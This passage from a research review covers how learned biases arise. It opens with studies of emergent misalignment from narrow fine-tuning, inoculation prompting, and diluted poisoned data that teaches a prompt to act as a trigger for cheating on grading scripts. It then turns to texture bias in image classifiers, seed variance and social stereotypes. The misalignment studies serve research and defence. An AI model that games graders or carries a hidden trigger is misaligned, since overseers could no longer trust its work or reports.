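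Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on existing structure. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that a model could learn that behaviour without the misalignment. The model had also been through instruction training, so the structure may not have come from pretraining.

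### The form of the examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model does not change character completely, although the word "persona" suggests that it does. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models included recent ones such as Qwen3.5-27B. In models that were only instructed to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance.

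The correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer. For the three advice datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful reply. The results are evidence against a uniform switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with a persona feature that becomes more active on prompts like those in training.

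Format alone had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the direction in each model's activation space that separated misaligned from aligned answers, and compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

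| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found one direction shared across datasets, but those datasets all gave advice. In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.3%. Different datasets can therefore make a model misaligned through different features.

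Format may also explain why some human writing causes misalignment and some doesn't. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination among the top documents. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Zhang and colleagues did get misalignment from human writing, using answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, so the question-and-answer form seems to matter. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones, so bad content can't explain the whole effect in that experiment.

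### How robust the effect is

In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, fine-tuning on insecure code produced misalignment with both random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Those two models had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect grew with size across all the models tested. But misalignment does not generally require a model that large. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tried, and Vetter and colleagues found substantial rates of misalignment in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen datasets, found no clear relation between misalignment and model size.

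The security-course control doesn't always replicate either. In Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, insecure code led to misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and the same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5% to 8.0%. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on educational code, but a step on ordinary chat pushed it harder than either.

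Some of the variation comes from the evaluation. Nadaf found that the judging model used only about ten different scores, so a rate based on a cut-off at 30 mostly measures how often it gave one particular score. Li and colleagues compared their own judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60, which is good enough for averages but poor for single answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. Deception rose most consistently, and every model became less coherent.

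Differences in response length can also distort results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. Wang and colleagues had also reported fast re-alignment, with only 0.1% of answers misaligned after 35 training steps on secure code. That result may be sound, but it also needs to be checked for the effect of response length.

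### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting changes which explanation of the training data is easiest to learn. Tan and colleagues begin the training examples with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune the model, and then test it without the instruction. In their simplest experiment, they rewrote answers to maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested without that instruction, but still often in capitals.

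The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, examples of cheating on graded tasks, and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 1% under a neutral prompt and 90% under the evil one. The initial update to that answer's score is proportional to one minus its probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. This would also explain the result of the security-course control, because the student's request already makes insecure code the expected answer.

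Two experiments support this account. In the first, an instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In the second, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capital letters. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as naming Spanish outright, but "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect, for reasons that remain unclear.

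Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. A system prompt about writing code could still bring out misalignment in the inoculated models, even though they had seen no such prompt in training. The exact wording of the inoculation prompt also matters, since "malice" worked better than "evil". Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers.

Mixing inoculated examples with clean ones can strengthen the hidden trait. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on programming answers that cheated, with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, no more than before fine-tuning. When cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers under a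 normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but didn't change under the normal one.

Their explanation uses a simple regression model. In the cheating examples alone, the programming task and the prompt both predict cheating perfectly, and the preference for small weights leads the model to associate cheating with the task. When clean examples are mixed in, only a fifth of the programming tasks involve cheating, but the prompt still predicts it every time, so the model learns to treat the prompt as the signal to cheat. Testing either part of the data separately would not reveal this effect.

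## The dispute over texture bias in image classifiers

One of the most influential claims about learned bias is that image classifiers recognise objects by texture, while people use shape. Later researchers attributed this finding to the training images, the routine cropping and recolouring of those images, and the test used to measure the bias.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts pixels until a trained network's activations match one source picture in layout and another in texture. The source pictures showed 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as bear, bottle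 and truck. The tested networks had classified all of them correctly. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side.

The score counts the answers that match the shape, $n_s$, and those that match the texture, $n_t$:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the picture's shape nor its texture. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had lower shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

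To find the cause, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. They also tested networks that can only combine evidence from separate windows of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network's top five guesses included the correct label 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, so small local patterns predict ImageNet labels well. On the repainted pictures, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%.

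Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The repainting experiment partly supports this, because it shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to use shape when texture is useless. But it doesn't show which cue the network would rely on if both were equally predictive, which is the test that would reveal an inductive bias.

### Architecture, objective and augmentation

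Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for an inductive bias by training new networks on conflict images, some to name the shape and others the texture. The cleanest version used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter was the shape and the small one the texture, and both tasks had the same best possible score. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned the large letter faster and from fewer examples.

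This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that shape is easier to decode than texture from an untrained network. It is fairly good evidence against a strong built-in preference for texture, although each network had only one useful cue to learn.

The researchers then returned to ImageNet and varied one part of the training at a time. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 barely changed its shape bias, which was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%.

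The training objective had a larger effect. For each objective, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on ImageNet labels. With a ResNet-50, shape bias was 21.9% for ordinary classification, 14.4% for a method that matches altered copies of an image, 32.3% for predicting how far an image has been rotated, and 37.0% for the contrastive method SimCLR. But SimCLR also uses stronger image alterations. Ordinary classification with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's higher shape bias.

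*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that the training signal also affects texture bias. Standard image encoders still mostly followed texture on conflict images, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels, had by far the largest effect in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. The standard recipe crops each photograph to a random rectangle that may cover as little as 8% of it. This often removes part of an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Using a central crop instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also raised it, and the effects added up. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above.

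| Change to training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
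| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers matching the shape more than tripled, so the higher score doesn't come only from a loss of texture recognition. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. In every row, more than 30% of answers matched neither cue.

Augmentation changes how well each cue predicts the label in the images the network receives. Tight crops make outlines less reliable, while blur and noise make texture less reliable. Much of the measured texture bias can therefore come from these differences in reliability, even though the designer did not choose the crops to favour texture.

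*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports an even larger effect from training that imitates the development of infant vision. Shape bias rose from 34% to 85% when sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour all followed the human pattern. It reached 73% with contrast sensitivity alone and 41% with sharpness alone.

### Removing one cue at a time

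In all of this work the researchers took the conflict images as a fair measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to them:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. A picture with the "texture" of a chair may contain recognisable pieces of chairs, as well as their colours.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, and networks tend to favour cues that fill more of the image.
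- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The original paper contains some evidence on the last two points. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as the objection about backgrounds would predict, though the researchers found the results hard to interpret. In another control, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and choose the texture. But these participants answered using the same icons, so the result doesn't address the objection about the answer screen.

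Burgert and colleagues tested what happens when one cue is damaged, instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered each in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces damages the object's overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also damages the shape of its parts. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

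| | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

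A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was damaged. A modern training recipe, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, raised accuracy kept under local shape damage to 62%. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite a modern recipe, so training does not fully explain how much a network depends on local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

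The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare directly because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. In a control with an 8-by-8 grid, drawing those edges over unshuffled photographs cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy. Full shuffling cut it to 6.9%, so the edges explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

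The same control shows that the gain from modern training must come mostly from something other than tolerance of artificial edges, such as using more of the information that survives inside the pieces. The recipe might build that tolerance because it pastes rectangles from one image into another. But the edges alone hurt the modern ResNet-50 about as much, leaving it with 55.4%, while full shuffling left it with 34.4%.

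The features a network relies on also depend on the task. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, networks retained on average 62% of their accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was damaged. Telling a dog from a car requires less surface detail than telling one dog breed from another. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch in other fields, networks for satellite images relied more heavily on texture, and networks for medical images often relied on colour.

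These results are compatible with the original ones. Suppose a network scores "cat" against "elephant" as $2t+s$, where texture $t$ and shape $s$ are each $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for an elephant. For an ordinary cat, removing texture leaves a score of 1 and removing shape leaves 2, so the network is right either way. For a cat with elephant skin, the score is $-2+1=-1$, so the network outputs "elephant". This network classifies by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, but it loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

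### Recognisability and the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. The participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Hermann and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the original data, where people told to name the texture were right 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People can hardly choose a texture they can't identify, so the human score of 95.9% reflects both a preference for shape and the difficulty of identifying the textures.

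A more general problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. In measurements by Kim and colleagues, the strongest version of adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%, but the network did worse than an ordinary one on their own test of shape recognition. Storing a network's numbers at very low precision also raised its shape bias while making it worse at recognising both cues.

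Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits are not among the 16, the test counts the answer as "cat". This can make a network seem to recognise a cue much more often than it does. For an ordinary ResNet-50, though, using all 1,000 labels lowers the shape bias from 22% to just under 20%, so the restriction did not create that network's texture bias.

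Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. The score for each cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. A correct first choice earns 1, a correct second choice 0.5, and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. The network restricted to windows of 9 pixels scores 0.05 and 0.72, as one would expect from a network that cannot see an outline as a whole.

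A different choice of categories could break the near-tie for ResNet-50. The shape images show ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture images show ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, training methods designed to promote shape no longer produced a significant shift towards it. White outlines also look very unlike photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues had preferred conflict images to sketches.

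Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' method. They argue that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on a relative measure. When they applied it to networks trained with methods that should strengthen the use of shape, they found either no change or a shift towards texture for several of these training methods. The complaint about a relative measure seems only partly fair, because Burgert and colleagues divide by accuracy on unaltered photographs, not by performance on the competing cue, and report each cue separately. The unexpected result isn't necessarily an error either. A network that learns to use shape as well as texture may tolerate damage to shape better because it can still use texture.

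### What survives of the original claim

Each test measures a different property of the same network.

| Test | What it measures | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | Which cue prevails when two disagree | Texture in about 78% of the answers that match either |
| Damaging one cue | Whether the remaining information is enough | Keeps 80% of its accuracy with weak texture, 28% with damaged local shape |
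| Showing one cue alone | How well the network recognises that cue | 0.56 for shape, 0.57 for texture |

The measurement is reproducible. Three groups have found a shape bias of about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images. The low shape bias persists even in networks that are much better at recognising shape. A ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data) with a modern recipe scored 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, but its shape bias on the conflict images was only 21%.

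The evidence does not support the broader claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. Damage to local shape makes them much less accurate, and they can recognise some objects from outlines alone. The contrast with people is also less certain than the figures of 95.9% and 22% suggest, because style transfer made many textures unrecognisable to people. People still cope better than an ordinary ResNet-50 with every kind of image damage that Burgert and colleagues tested.

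A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network uses an object's overall shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained on the repainted photographs lost accuracy at about the same rate as an ordinary one when image patches were shuffled or rotated. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests the use of overall shape more directly, with pairs of images that depict different objects using the same patches in different arrangements. Vision transformers trained without labels or with captions, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did best, ahead of networks of similar accuracy trained only on category labels.

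The evidence is weak for the claim in the original paper's subtitle that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The network trained only on repainted photographs had the highest shape bias, 81%, but its ImageNet accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, and it was no better at locating objects. The network that improved on both tasks had trained on ordinary and repainted photographs together, then on ordinary ones alone. Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias at 22.9%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 22.2%. Its gains must have come from some other effect of the repainted photographs, perhaps more varied training data.

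## Tracing a learned bias to its cause

Researchers first attributed the texture bias of image classifiers to the training photographs, and then to how the photographs were cropped during training. When the effect of one factor depends on another, we can't assign each a definite share of the result, although arguments like these usually assume we can.

### Two factors and one change

Suppose a researcher trains two architectures on two datasets and records the percentage of conflict images that each network classifies by shape.

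| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 20 | 30 |
| Architecture B | 25 | 60 |

Moving from A on dataset 1 to B on dataset 2 raises the score by 40 points. If the researcher changes the architecture first, the score goes from 20 to 25 and then, with the new data, to 60, so the architecture accounts for 5 points and the data for 35. If she changes the data first, the score goes from 20 to 30 and then to 60, so the architecture accounts for 30 points and the data for 10. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

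The discrepancy is the interaction between the two factors:

$$60 - 30 - 25 + 20 = 25$$

The new architecture alone adds 5 points, and the new dataset alone adds 10. The remaining 25 points of the 40-point gain appear only when both are present. Splitting those 25 points evenly would credit the architecture with 17.5 points and the dataset with 22.5, but the even split is a convention rather than a finding about the networks.

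Whether two factors interact also depends on how their effects are measured. If B had scored 40 and 60, the second dataset would have added 10 points for A and 20 for B, which is an interaction. But it would have multiplied both scores by 1.5, so there would be no interaction if the effects were measured as ratios.

We can answer narrower questions. For architecture B, switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 raises the score by 35 points. "The data caused it" makes sense as shorthand for a comparison like this, where everything else is held fixed at a stated value.

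Interactions are common in practice. In the grammar experiments, small language models learned the hierarchical rule only when they had both suitable sentences and a loss that scored those sentences. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports what looks like an interaction within the random seed. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between pairs of cities, using examples that lay entirely within the Americas or entirely outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models, although their final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band.

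Yang and Park took the initial weights and data orders from ten seeds and pretrained a model for every combination. The best seed originally scored 41%. Its initial weights averaged 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other initial weights. Across all ten seeds, the original score had almost no correlation with how well the seed's weights or data order did in other combinations. Neither the weights nor the order alone can therefore explain the good results. However, Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so tiny numerical differences that grew during training may explain part of the pattern.

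### Factors that don't stay separate

Few experiments change only one thing. If a researcher removes Reddit posts from a corpus but trains for the same number of tokens, every other source makes up a larger share of the training data. A new architecture often needs a new learning rate or optimiser, and the optimiser alone can change whether a network relies on a digit's shape or on a stray pixel.

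Matching models on one measure can also make them differ on another. To rule out differences in pretraining loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of their models from the point where each had first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. But some models had needed 230,000 steps to reach that loss and others 656,000, so their training times differed almost threefold. Similarly, a transformer and a convolutional network can be matched on number of weights, compute or accuracy, but rarely on all three.

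The developers of many commercial models haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't remove one source and retrain the model, or even check how often a stereotype appeared in the text. Most of the careful work therefore uses a few open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have released both the data and copies of the weights saved during training.

### Chance differences between runs

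Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning can change which rule a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all the networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

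McCoy and colleagues also tested sentence pairs that swap subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across networks, so a study that trained only one could have reported almost any result about whether BERT uses word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the networks using syntax and those using word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

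D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those networks may behave very differently on other data. When the training data favour a shortcut, by contrast, every run should show the same defect.

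Fifty ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened images, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the seed matters much more for some features than for others.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. They measured how strongly the networks' associations between gender and occupation correlated with US employment figures. In a sentence-similarity task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks and was only weakly related to accuracy on the task. Networks that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another. They argue that a single result on such a test describes one trained model, not an architecture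 or a learning algorithm.

When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance in accuracy. It explained 90% in another set of seven models, but that figure is inflated because they chose those seven to span the range from worst to best.

Yang and Park then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models reached 28% and 27% accuracy on the mixed questions. When the poor models were trained to copy the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. This is direct evidence that the pretrained representation affects what fine-tuning can achieve, though they could not say which property of the representation matters.

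Some apparent differences between training runs come from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 0.21. Most of the spread came from runs making different mistakes on a small set of examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, so an error bar based only on the number of questions would have been far too narrow.

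Estimates of seed noise from a few runs are imprecise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Each reported figure comes from five runs and is therefore uncertain by about a third, so the lower observed value could reflect either an interaction between the two sources or chance.

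### Swapping instruction data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance in one experimental design. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists first described in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of testing equipment to allocate to a project. In another version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score compares the two answers and runs from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model is biased in the direction typical of people.

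In a design they call cross-tuning, they fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 was originally used for OLMo and Flan for T5. They ran all four combinations with three seeds each.

Individual bias scores sometimes changed a lot with the seed. OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with three seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. On average, though, bias scores varied only slightly more across seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge.

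To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group. The average score was 0.104 when they grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same ordering in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

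The result supports the claim that pretraining matters more than instruction data, but not a strong version of "planted in pretraining". Models with the same pretrained network were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different ones, and models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer. Most of the distance between models came from something else, such as the random seed.

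Belief bias and negativity bias show details that are not visible in the overall pattern. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and negativity bias is the tendency to give extra weight to bad news. The scores for both are averaged over three seeds, and those for belief bias are for valid arguments.

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
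|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

For belief bias, changing the pretrained model moves the score by about 0.3, while changing the instructions hardly affects it. For negativity bias, the instructions seem to matter more. But the scores behind that row vary widely between seeds (the first entry is the average of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10), and a few such patterns will arise by chance among 32 biases.

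Even with more seeds, the clusters couldn't show that pretraining data caused the biases. "Pretrained model" here covers every difference between OLMo and T5, including architecture, size and pretraining objective as well as text. It also covers some of the fine-tuning settings, because the researchers kept each model's original ones. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps with 128 examples per step, and T5 for about 16,000 steps with 64.

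The causal model behind the study assumes that the seed changes how a bias shows in a model's outputs but not the underlying tendency. If so, averaging over seeds recovers that tendency. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, and the BERT runs that settled in separate basins suggest that a fine-tuning seed can change the tendency too.

The fine-tuning method may also have made pretraining look more important than it is. To save compute, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds a learned correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions recovered at least 85% of the original gain in general knowledge, but they did not always reproduce the biases. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the three LoRA runs on Flan averaged 0.10 and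 0.19. If this kind of fine-tuning produces weaker biases than full fine-tuning, a comparison based on it will understate the effect of instruction data. The Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, which partly answers this objection, but six models from several developers are a small, uncontrolled sample.

Comparing two pretrained networks and two instruction sets also can't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning has the larger effect in general, because the result depends on how different the alternatives are. OLMo and T5 differ in almost every respect, while Tulu-2 and Flan are both broad collections of helpful answers. Fine-tuning would have looked much more powerful if the two datasets had been secure and insecure code, since 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to misalign GPT-4o.

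### Social biases over 780 checkpoints

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social stereotypes throughout training. They evaluated more than 780 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), including models from ten random seeds and 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Their main benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after an adjustment for length.

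In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model's general language ability improved. They then changed little, even when developers trained the model to follow instructions. Larger OLMo models and Pythia showed a similar pattern.

Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 46% of all CrowS-Pairs and in only 21% of the pairs about religion, though a score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. Some of the preference must come from the wording or length of the sentences, so changes in the score are easier to interpret than its distance from 50%.

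To connect the biases to the data, Yahia and colleagues counted how often words occurred near each other in samples of the pretraining text. For a group $u$ and a trait $v$, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Models tended to prefer the stereotype more on pairs where the corpus linked the group more strongly to the stereotyped trait. This relationship held after an adjustment for word frequency and sentence length, and it was consistently present from step 2,000 onwards. It is what one would expect if models learn stereotypes from co-occurring words, but nobody changed the co-occurrences, so another property of the same texts could be responsible.

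The study's other parts did involve changing something, though not always the thing in question.

| Evidence | What varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Nothing but training time | When a bias appears |
| Word co-occurrence | Nothing | Whether biases follow patterns in the text |
| Ten seeds | Initial weights and batches | How much chance matters |
| 25 data mixtures | Pretraining data, one run each | Effects larger than the seed noise |
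| Activation patching | Activations in a trained model | Where the model computes a preference |

The ten seeds came from PolyPythias, a set of repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released for this kind of work. In the versions with 410 million weights, the gap between the lowest and highest seeds was 3.94 points for the overall CrowS-Pairs score and 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. Yahia and colleagues conclude that an overall score can hide large differences within categories.

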